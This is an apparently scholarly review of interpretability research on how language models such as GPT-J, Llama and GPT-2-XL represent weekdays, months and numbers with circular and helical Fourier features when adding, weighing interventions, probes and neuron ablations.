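Gupta and colleagues repeated their test with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions and again got a stepped response when they changed the weekday at layer 2, so the prompts don't explain the difference. On the same questions, changing the answer's activation at layer 28 gave a smooth response.

The depth of the layer explains it better. At layer 28 the model has almost finished its computation, and the logits are close to weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. As the activation moves from Monday's position to Tuesday's, Monday's logit falls and Tuesday's rises, whether or not the points between them mean anything. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can suppress small differences near a weekday and enlarge them in the gaps between weekdays. Gupta and colleagues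 found that the contrast between weekdays and gaps grew from layer to layer.

The smooth result therefore doesn't show that the ring is continuous, and steps after an early change don't prove that it is discrete, since later layers might round a continuous quantity to the nearest day. The tests with clock times and web text are better evidence on this point, because they check whether the gaps represent anything.

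### Uncertainty moves points towards the centre

In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment, a point between Monday and Tuesday makes the model divide its probability between the two days. This split expresses uncertainty about the day, not a time between the days such as midnight. The points between days might still have a meaning if the model itself used them to represent uncertainty.

Gupta and colleagues gave a language model sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varied the balance between the two days, and recorded the layer 28 activation at the full stop. As the balance became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle. At an even split they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the sentence clearly pointed to one day, but no further from the line joining the centre to the nearest weekday. When the sentence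 favoured the other day, most activations lay on that day's line, so the model seemed to switch between days without stopping between them.

The pattern held for five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds. It is clearest when the two days are two or three apart. The spokes of adjacent days are so close that their clusters overlap, which makes the pattern harder to see where a continuous ring would matter most.

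Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday. The model was less certain of its answers when it added more days. Averages for different ranges of added days formed separate rings, stacked in a shape like a curved cylinder, and the days were still in order around each of the first three rings. Uncertainty mostly changes which ring a point is on, not how far round the ring it is.

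All of this evidence concerns weekdays, which take only seven values. Gupta and colleagues accept that the weekdays' circular arrangement is real but leave open whether a continuous quantity, such as colour, would fill the gaps between points. Separate work traces the arrangement to correlations in the training text. That explanation would not require anything to lie between the days.

### The toy circles have gaps too

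The rings in toy networks consist of separate states, just as the weekday rings in language models do. A network trained to add modulo 113 has embeddings for only 113 whole numbers, so it can't take 8½ as an input. When Nanda and colleagues fitted sines and cosines to such a network's activations, they could compare the fit with the network only at whole numbers. In a plot of the ring, researchers draw the curve between those points, or readers imagine it.

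Addition modulo p needs only p points in the right places, so both the clock and pizza algorithms could work with seven separate points for the weekdays as well as with a continuous circle. The pizza algorithm also uses positions between the points. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the direction of half past one. The network uses that midpoint to represent the pair of numbers being added and never learns to treat it as the number 1½.

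## Do language models add ordinary numbers on circles?

Weekdays and months wrap around, so a circle suits them. Ordinary numbers keep growing, but when we write them in base ten, the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two digits repeat every hundred. A language model that learns numbers from text could pick up those cycles.

### A rough size and a last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined how GPT-2-XL adds. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". No number was larger than 260, so each number and each answer was a single token. The fine-tuned model got 99.74 per cent of new sums right. They then used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding table to the residual stream partway through the model, as if there were no more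 layers. Between layers 20 and 30 (of 48), the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer and each MLP. For 15 + 93, most MLPs raised the logits of numbers close to 108, which they call approximation. Some MLPs and nearly all attention layers raised the logits of every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number, which they call classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers.

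Plotted against the possible answers, the logits consist mostly of some long waves plus short ones with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. These four short periods all come from a clock with ten hours: with p = 10, the formula T = p/k gives 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. (The period of 2.5 looks out of place, but such a wave makes exactly two turns every five numbers, so on whole numbers it encodes the remainder after division by 5.)

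Approximation and classification together are enough to add exactly. For 27 + 35:

- Period 2: both numbers are odd, so the answer is even.
- Period 5: the remainders are 2 and 0, so the answer has remainder 2.
- Period 10: the last digits are 7 and 5, which add to 12, so the answer ends in 2.

That leaves 2, 12, 22 and so on, and a rough estimate picks one of them. If we round 27 to 30 and get 65, the closest candidate is 62. Any estimate from 58 to 66 would lead to 62, while an estimate of 68 would lead to 72. The last digit already determines the remainders for periods 2 and 5, so in principle those periods add no information. But they help to separate neighbouring answers, since 61 and 62 are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

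Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these waves by removing either the long ones or the short ones (periods up to about 10) from the layers' outputs. The table shows the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which was 99.7 per cent with nothing removed.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

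Without the MLPs' long waves, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without attention's short waves, the model's errors were smaller than 6. (One passage in the paper mistakenly swaps the roles of the long and short waves.) Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate and attention mainly does modular addition. The table supports the claim about MLPs better than the claim about attention. The model still got 78 per cent of sums right without attention's short waves, and accuracy fell to 27 per cent only when the MLPs' short waves were removed too. So the MLPs must also carry much information about remainders. An attention layer that outputs a remainder might have copied it from an earlier MLP rather than computed it.

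The periodic codes come from pretraining, the model's original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it reached 94.44 per cent accuracy, showed no special short periods, and was often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 53.95 per cent from scratch. With a pretrained embedding table held fixed and all other weights trained from random values, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs. But the pretrained table also contains other things the model learned about numbers from text, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the circles caused the improvement.

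### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. They propose that the activation at the token for a number a is approximately

$$h_a \approx C\,B(a)$$

where B(a) is a list of nine quantities:

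$$a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}$$

C is a table of constants that gives each quantity its own direction in activation space. With only one circle, the numbers would lie on a helix, like the coils of a spring, because each step moves a little way round the circle and along the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles and one shared line a generalised helix.

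A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 359 showed clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The period of 100 was also strong, but the researchers chose it partly because we count in base ten. The method is somewhat fragile. Adding the number 360 removed the peak at period 2, because a wave that repeats every two numbers doesn't fit a whole number of times into a list of 361. The researchers otherwise kept to numbers below 100 because GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, with a sudden jump between 99 and 100.

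One way to test whether the models use the helix is to swap fitted activations into other sums. Suppose the model is computing 61 + 35. If it uses the helix, replacing the activation for 61 with the point for 27 on the fitted helix should raise the logit of 62, which is 27 + 35. The table shows the average rise in GPT-J over 100 pairs of sums, at the best layer for each method.

| What replaces the activation | Rise in the logit |
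|---|---|
| The real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86 per cent of the effect of the real activation. Most of this comes from the circles, since leaving out the linear part lowers the figure by only 5 percentage points. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix but does far worse, so the number of adjustable constants doesn't explain the helix's success. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the numbers in a random order, it had no useful effect. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still worked on the rest. Deleting the helix's directions from the activation did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation. Together, these results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses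 the helix when it adds.

The helix doesn't capture all the information the model represents about a number. It also performed better than the nine principal components when GPT-J subtracted 23, but worse when the model divided by 5 and dropped the remainder, multiplied by 1.5, or solved x − a = 0.

### Why the errors are so often ten

If the model scores answers as the clock algorithm does, we can calculate which wrong answers score nearly as high as the correct one. The table assumes that all four circles contribute equally to the score.

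| Off by | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the right answer had a lead of 2.41 over its closest rival. With the language model's circles, which have periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the lead over an answer that is off by 10 is only 0.19. The toy network's frequencies each favour different wrong answers, but here an answer that is off by 10 matches the right one exactly on three of the four circles. An answer that is off by 100 matches it on all four. For 27 + 35, this means 62 and 162 fall at the same point on every circle, so the linear part has to distinguish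 them.

GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. Of its wrong answers, 45.7 per cent are ten too small and 27.9 per cent are ten too large. If the model were failing to carry, answers that are ten too small would be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such increase. The errors probably arise when the model converts the helix into logits, whose strongest wave most often has a period of 10. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why errors of minus ten are more common. In practice the gap between 62 and 72 should be wider than in the table, because GPT-J's circle with period 100 is larger than the others.

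A line would avoid this problem but create a worse one, because positions on it are too imprecise for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. When they added numbers using positions on that line, they got under 20 per cent of sums up to 100 right, compared with over 80 per cent for GPT-J. Over that range, an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of about 1.6 for each number, and exact addition needs errors below one half. The circles allow far more room for error, since the ten last digits are 36 degrees apart on a circle.

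### How GPT-J gets from two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and describe four steps:

1. The model places each number on the helix at its own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

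In 27 + 35, for example, 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180 degrees on the circle with period 10, and their sum, 62, is at 72 degrees, the position for numbers ending in 2.

There is some evidence for each step. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for 84 per cent of the effect of all the heads together. Eleven of the 20 mainly copy the helices of the two inputs, five in late layers pass the answer's helix to the logits after the MLPs have built it, and the other four do some of both. Such copying could make attention seem to do modular addition in GPT-2-XL. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble a helix for a + b, and they affect the answer mostly through later layers. The MLPs after these act more directly on the logits.

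The neurons' pre-activations change in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted them with linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, using the helix's four periods. Up to layer 18, the important neurons respond mainly to waves in a and b separately, much as first-layer neurons do in toy networks. In later layers, they respond mainly to waves in a + b. The researchers then used the fitted values for the most important 1 per cent of neurons and replaced all the others with their averages. The model performed about three quarters as well as it did with the real values for that 1 per cent.

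They call the procedure the clock algorithm, since the model starts with circles for the two inputs and ends with circles for their sum. They conjecture that MLPs 14 to 18 produce the new helix using the clock's identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, but say they could not isolate that calculation. The pizza algorithm also ends with a sine and cosine of the summed angle, so finding a helix for a + b doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. One test would be to compare 27 + 32 with 27 + 37. On the circle with period 10, the last digits are opposite each other in the first sum and at the same point in the second. If the model uses the pizza algorithm, that circle should contribute almost nothing to the first sum and its full weight to the second.

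The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. It clearly uses the helix for the input numbers, but a helix for a + b explains less of what happens at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that its gated MLPs lead to other methods. A gated MLP multiplies one set of neuron values by another, which should make the clock's products easier to compute, so it is a little surprising that the model best equipped for the clock shows the weakest sign of it. (Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama also uses neurons for ordinary addition when it adds months.)

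### Rules of thumb in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an overlapping set of models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They argue that these models do arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb, or heuristics, rather than by following a single procedure.

Nikankin and colleagues give a similar overall picture of the model, in which a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last token and the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to do this. They plotted when each of these neurons is active. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds to any subtraction whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even,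 or when dividing the answer by some number leaves a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the logit of 158 a little, but none finds the answer on its own.

They sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into such types, but they chose the types after looking at the neurons and counted an overlap of 60 per cent as a match, which makes the figure less decisive. The interventions are better evidence. When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums to which that rule applies fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, more than on other sums. In Pythia, switching off the 25 neurons per layer most relevant to a given sum brought accuracy close to zero.

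These results don't rule out circles. A neuron that takes a weighted sum of the sine and cosine on the circle with period 10 would look like a rule about last digits in a plot if it were most active when the answer ends in 2. A neuron that reads the linear part or the circle with period 100 would look like a rule about a range. Even in a toy network that adds perfectly, a single neuron looks like a rule of thumb, and only many neurons together give the exact answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features for addition, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

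The disagreement is about whether the neurons' combined effect is simple. In the toy network of Nanda and colleagues it is, since five cosines explain 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the neurons' effects on the logits are periodic but too complicated to describe well with simple sines and cosines, which is closer to what Nikankin and colleagues would expect. Nikankin and colleagues also found that roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation, and that wrong answers occur because the relevant neurons add too little to the right logit, not because there are too few of them.

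Part of the dispute is about the word "algorithm". For Nikankin and colleagues, an algorithm must work for all numbers. GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so it doesn't have one in this sense, whatever shapes it uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark mean a series of steps that we can describe in terms of the helix. GPT-J can have such steps even if the components that carry them out are messy.

### Digits and lookup tables

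Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined models' errors. When they asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers at a time, most wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last one. If the model stored a number as a single quantity, errors should cluster just above and below the right answer.

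They then trained probes, simple read-outs that predict information from a model's activations. Each probe maps the activation to a circle with ten positions, one for each value of a digit. On numbers not used in training, the probes got every digit right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was no more than about 20 per cent, and a probe that read the whole number from one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1 per cent of the time. Mistral splits numbers into single digits before it processes them, but Llama has one token for each number up to 999, so its tokens don't force it to keep the digits separate.

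A digit code is nearly the same as the helix. The last digit is a position on the circle with period 10. The tens digit stays the same from 20 to 29 and then jumps, while the helix moves steadily round the circle with period 100. But if we turn that circle back by 16 degrees, every number from 20 to 29 falls within about 16 degrees of the position for the digit 2. Neighbouring digits' positions are 36 degrees apart, so a probe can read every tens digit correctly from a smooth circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise describe decimal digits as a helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

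Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the digit circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle in layer 3. Moving the 7, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended answer only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and came close about half the time. This worked much better than a change along a single direction, which succeeded in less than 1 per cent of cases, but much less well than swapping in a whole helix. Changing one circle leaves the rest of the number's representation unchanged, so the model receives a tens digit of 2 along with other signs that the number is still 375. This conflict may explain some of the failures.

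Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) used a different method, which replaces a model's MLPs with a component whose features are easier to interpret, then traces how those features affect each other and the answer. The researchers applied it to addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. According to *Paper of the Day*, a set of reading notes on the work, some features represent only the last digit, some an exact range, and some a fuzzy range. A reader's review of *Circuit Tracing* gives 36 + 59 = 95 as an example and mentions a feature for sums of about 92. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's companion study, describes another feature that works like an entry in a lookup table, responding to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promoting answers ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

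Zhou and colleagues found the same division into a rough size and a last digit in GPT-2-XL. Nothing in the lookup features points to circles, but the method might hide them. It favours features that are active only occasionally, and Engels and colleagues saw that sparse autoencoders, which also favour such features, split a circle into many separate directions. A hundred lookup entries for pairs of last digits could therefore be pieces of one calculation on the circle with period 10, or they could be a real table.

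The accounts are more compatible on how models represent numbers than on how they combine them. Helices, digit circles and features for last digits can all describe the same code, which heuristic neurons can read. But the claim that GPT-J adds angles by multiplying sines and cosines conflicts with the claim that it looks up pairs of digits, and neither the helix nor the neuron plots show which is right.

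### Why different models arrive at the same periods

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, despite large differences in size and design. They found the same periods in much older word embeddings and in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. The periods in the count presumably come from people's fondness for round numbers.

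A peak in a Fourier transform is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned remainders. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can read remainders only if the model has some periodic signal, but that even an arbitrarily strong signal can leave the probe close to guessing. Their proof writes a number as n = r + mT, where r is its remainder, and places it at position Ar + Bm on a line. The signal's strength depends only on A, which sets how far apart the average positions for different remainders are. A probe's ability to separate the remainders also depends on B, which spreads out numbers with the same remainder. With T = 10, A = 1 and B = 10, the positions form the ordinary number line, where numbers ending in 7 are scattered among the others.

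Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text to see which ones learn readable remainders. They scored linear probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For the last digit, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. They then changed the transformer's training text:

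| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each passage | 45.0 |
| Passages only two tokens long | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between passages | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

All these versions produced the same peaks. To learn usable remainders, the transformer therefore needs to see which words and other numbers appear with each number. Fu and colleagues say that several researchers, including Nanda's and Zhou's groups, inferred too much from Fourier peaks. This criticism is a little harsh, since both groups also removed frequencies and measured how much performance dropped.

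Training on sums alone can also produce readable remainders, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If each token holds up to three digits, a nine-digit sum takes three tokens. Each token of the answer is the sum of two input tokens, plus any carry, modulo 1,000, so the model is doing modular addition. Networks trained on such sums always learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10. With three-digit sums, where each number is a single token, nothing wraps around, and what the networks learned depended on the random starting weights and the training method. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2-XL learned no short periods when they trained it from scratch on single-token sums.

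The results also depend on the base, as Fu and colleagues found when they trained networks on six-digit sums in other bases. In base 15, the remainders that probes could read were those for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of numbers that share no factors, as the Chinese Remainder Theorem requires, while 16 is not.

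### Compared with the toy networks

| | Toy networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition that wraps at p | Ordinary addition |
| Periods | p/k, with k differing between runs | 2, 5 and 10, usually with something longer |
| Linear part | Not needed | Helps to fix the size of the answer |
| Typical error on new sums | Almost none | Off by 10 |
| Learning of periodic codes | Use on new sums appears suddenly | Gradual |

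Toy networks and language models differ most clearly in their periods. With a prime modulus, multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor gives the same table of sums with the labels rearranged. This turns one frequency into another, so the task favours none of them, and which ones a toy network uses depends on its random starting weights. In text, base ten favours particular periods. It would therefore have been wrong to predict from the toy networks that language models would use a few arbitrary frequencies that change from model to model.

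The linear part has no counterpart in modular addition, where 62 and 162 would be the same answer if the modulus were 100. Ordinary addition has to distinguish them, which either a line or a circle with a long enough period can do. GPT-J's line seems to contribute relatively little to two-digit sums, since the circles perform well without it.

Like the toy networks, language models use several circles at once, each of which narrows down the answer. In GPT-J, the neurons that first combine the two numbers also respond to waves in each number separately, as they do in the toy networks. The evidence that language models use periodic codes to add is about as good as the evidence for weekdays, and better in one respect, because Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the code from the inputs to the answer. They couldn't explain how the model gets from two helices to one, which is the step where the clock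 and pizza algorithms differ.

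## Does a language model use the circle of months to add to a month?

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds to a month by first converting it to an ordinary number. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does the addition on circles, but they have the periods that language models use for plain sums, such as 2, 5 and 10, and not a period of 12. If the model added months the way a toy network adds numbers, it would make half a turn of a twelve-point circle, from August to February.

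### The model's mistakes

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?", along with similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. They also gave it plain sums of two numbers up to 100. When the amount added was no more than one full cycle, Llama got 82 per cent of months, 92 per cent of weekdays and 97 per cent of hours right. The table covers additions of up to two cycles, and separates questions whose answer runs past the end of the cycle (past December, say) from the rest.

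| Task | Stays within the cycle | Runs past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

Moving around a circle is no harder from November than from January, so Feucht and colleagues take these mistakes as a sign that the model treats the months as having a start and an end.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the mistakes depend on the prompt. Of the 144 questions with steps of one to twelve months, 78 run past December. Llama-3.1-8B got about two thirds of those 78 right. But with the wording that Engels and colleagues used, Llama 3 8B missed only one of all 144. The newer version of the model isn't to blame either, since Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same wording and it got 95 per cent right. (Both of these groups counted only the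 twelve months as possible answers, which makes the task a little easier.)

### Swapping a few directions between prompts

To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method looks for a small set of directions in activation space that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. It works on pairs of prompts:

1. Run the model on "six months after October" and save the activation at the last token.
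2. Run it on "two months after April", but replace the part of the activation that lies along the chosen directions with the saved part.
3. If those directions carry the starting month and nothing else, the model should now answer "two months after October", which is December.
4. Adjust the directions until the model gives the expected answer as often as possible, then test them on new pairs.

If the columns of a table R are the chosen directions, the new activation is

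$$h = h_{\text{original}} + R\,(R^{T}h_{\text{saved}} - R^{T}h_{\text{original}})$$

For months and weekdays the search used at most 8 directions out of 4,096, and for hours and plain sums at most 16.

The swaps show that the model combines the two inputs in layer 18 (of 32). Attention copies the number of months to the last token at about layer 15 and the starting month by layer 18. Just before that layer's MLP, swapping either input gave the expected answer in 93 to 99 per cent of test pairs for months, weekdays and hours. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often. By then, swapping the answer itself worked 85 per cent of the time for months and more often for the other tasks. Plain sums show the same change in layer 18, although their two inputs were harder to separate (swaps worked 62 and 64 per cent of the time).

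Feucht and colleagues then looked for circles and found the starting month's circle at that month's token in nearly every layer. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs. This fits poorly with the toy algorithm, which ends its addition with a point on the answer's circle. But they searched only the five strongest principal components, and a circle can be present in weaker ones. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues saw the circle of answers only after subtracting what each input alone could predict.

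### Three and fifteen are both March

Swaps between month questions and plain sums give a much sharper test. On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so if the model adds by turning that circle, it is impossible to tell from the result whether the total was 3 or 15.

Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that carries the answer to a month question and put it into an unrelated sum at layer 18. When the month question was "six months after August", the model completed the sum with 14. Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. Over 60 per cent of the swaps gave the expected total or that total plus 100, and none made the model more likely to output a month.

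The swap raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and 114 was sometimes the most probable answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that months never require a hundreds digit. Confusing 14 with 114 is also what we'd expect from the circles for ordinary numbers, where the two coincide. A circle of period 12 would instead confuse 14 with 2 and 26.

The swap also works on questions the model gets wrong. For "twenty months after October", the model gives the wrong month, but the swap can recover the correct total of 30. Swaps from failed month questions recovered the correct total 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the model added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

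In the other direction, putting the result of 6 + 8 into any month question should make the model answer February. These swaps worked about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly, and at least 40 per cent of the time on all three tasks.

A search that optimises directions can find ones that control the output without being part of the model's normal calculation. That is unlikely to explain these swaps, because the researchers searched for the directions separately for each task and never trained them to make a month question produce a number. The results are strong evidence that the model represents a total above 12 before it arrives at a month.

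The results for weekdays are messier. When Feucht and colleagues moved weekday answers into sums, the numbers came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. When they steered the model in another experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. They say they have no good explanation for how the model numbers the days. But the two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 are the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, the ones they steered for weekdays.

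### Steering with circles learned from sums

The swaps show that the model represents the total, but not that it does so on circles. To test for circles, Feucht and colleagues trained Fourier probes on plain sums. Each pair of probes reads the sine and cosine of the total at one period from the last token's activation. Without further training, the probes also showed circles for months, weekdays and hours at layer 18.

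They then used the probes to change the total. For each period, they read the point's angle and its distance from the centre, and replaced it with a point at the angle for the new total. "Four months after March" has a total of 7, so the answer is July. Setting the circles to 6 should make it June. For months they steered five circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. (The three shortest would not be enough, because February and December, 2 and 12, coincide on all of them.)

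On average this shifted probability to the intended answer in every task. That is good evidence that circles learned from sums affect the months, but the researchers had to place each point ten times as far from the centre as normal. Even then, the results varied between prompts. The intervention worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the company behind the study, says in a footnote that the story is "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

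The swaps worked without such enlargement. So the directions found by the search probably carry information about the total that the circles don't, and this extra information outweighs a changed circle of normal size. It might be a linear code for the total's magnitude, or circles with periods that nobody steered.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, extended the month questions to totals of up to 96. Llama-3.1-8B got only 36.3 per cent of these right. Fine-tuning it on the questions with totals up to 24, about a fifth of the set, raised its accuracy on the whole set to 71.9 per cent. At layer 18, the total's circles with base-ten periods became much cleaner (their R² rose by 0.23 on average), while those with other periods hardly changed (0.04). So training that rewarded the model only for naming the right month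 improved its circles for ordinary numbers.

Todd and colleagues next trained the model only to place the starting month and the number of months closer to their ideal points on eight circles at layer 18, with no reward for correct answers. Accuracy reached 73.3 per cent, as good as ordinary fine-tuning. But when they copied the improved circles from either fine-tuned model into the original one, accuracy rose only to 37.3 per cent, no more than when they copied random directions. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions that had changed most. Training on the circles evidently improves the calculation, but most of the improvement is elsewhere in the activation.

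### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the neurons that produce the total. They scored each neuron in layer 18's MLP by how much of its output lies along the directions that carry the answer. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP, that stood out for plain sums. All the neurons that stood out for months and weekdays were among those 28, as were all but one of those for hours.

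The table shows accuracy when the researchers set either these neurons or all the other neurons in the same MLP to zero. All other layers stayed as they were, and the steps are within one cycle. (The starting accuracies differ slightly from those given earlier, most of all for hours.)

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
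| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The same few neurons clearly matter for all four tasks. They account for most of this MLP's contribution, but accuracy without them stays well above chance, so other parts of the model must be able to do part of the computation. When only these 28 neurons remain, most of the errors are on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods.

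The neurons also matter when the question is worded differently, although the model does badly on some wordings even with them. When asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, it was right only 19 per cent of the time, and 13 per cent without the 28 neurons.

The neurons fall into groups by period, much as in the toy network of Nanda and colleagues. A neuron with period 5 responds to every fifth total, and its output lies in the plane of the circle with period 5. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined output of the period-5 neurons points to 2 on that circle, because 22 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. The other groups do the same for their own periods, so each group does modular addition as a toy network does, but with a modulus that suits ordinary numbers.

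One of the neurons responds when an even and an odd number are added, and another responds when both numbers are even. Removing just these two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Zhou and colleagues had proposed that short periods play this role in GPT-2-XL.

Goodfire suggests that the model reuses its addition neurons because it has a limited number of parameters and training rewards sharing them between related tasks. This explanation of how the reuse arose is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

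### Do the gates do the clock's multiplication?

The clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply in the toy network of Zhong and colleagues. Llama's MLPs have a more direct way. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate reading g and an "up" reading u, and outputs

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large.

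Feucht and colleagues found that many of the 28 neurons (17 in the hours task) read one input through the gate and the other through u. They call these neurons split. The other neurons are mixed, reading both inputs through both routes. In one split neuron, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and u responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Feucht and colleagues suggest that splitting lets the model combine the two inputs by multiplication, but they don't test whether the neurons compute the products in the clock's formulas.

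Whether these neurons run a clock is therefore a matter of inference. The arithmetic certainly allows it, because two split neurons with opposite readings can multiply exactly:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u + \mathrm{SiLU}(-g)\,(-u) = g\,u$$

If the gate reading is cos(wa) and the other reading is cos(wb), their product is cos(wa)cos(wb), one of the four products the clock uses. A gated network therefore doesn't need the approximation that a ReLU network needs.

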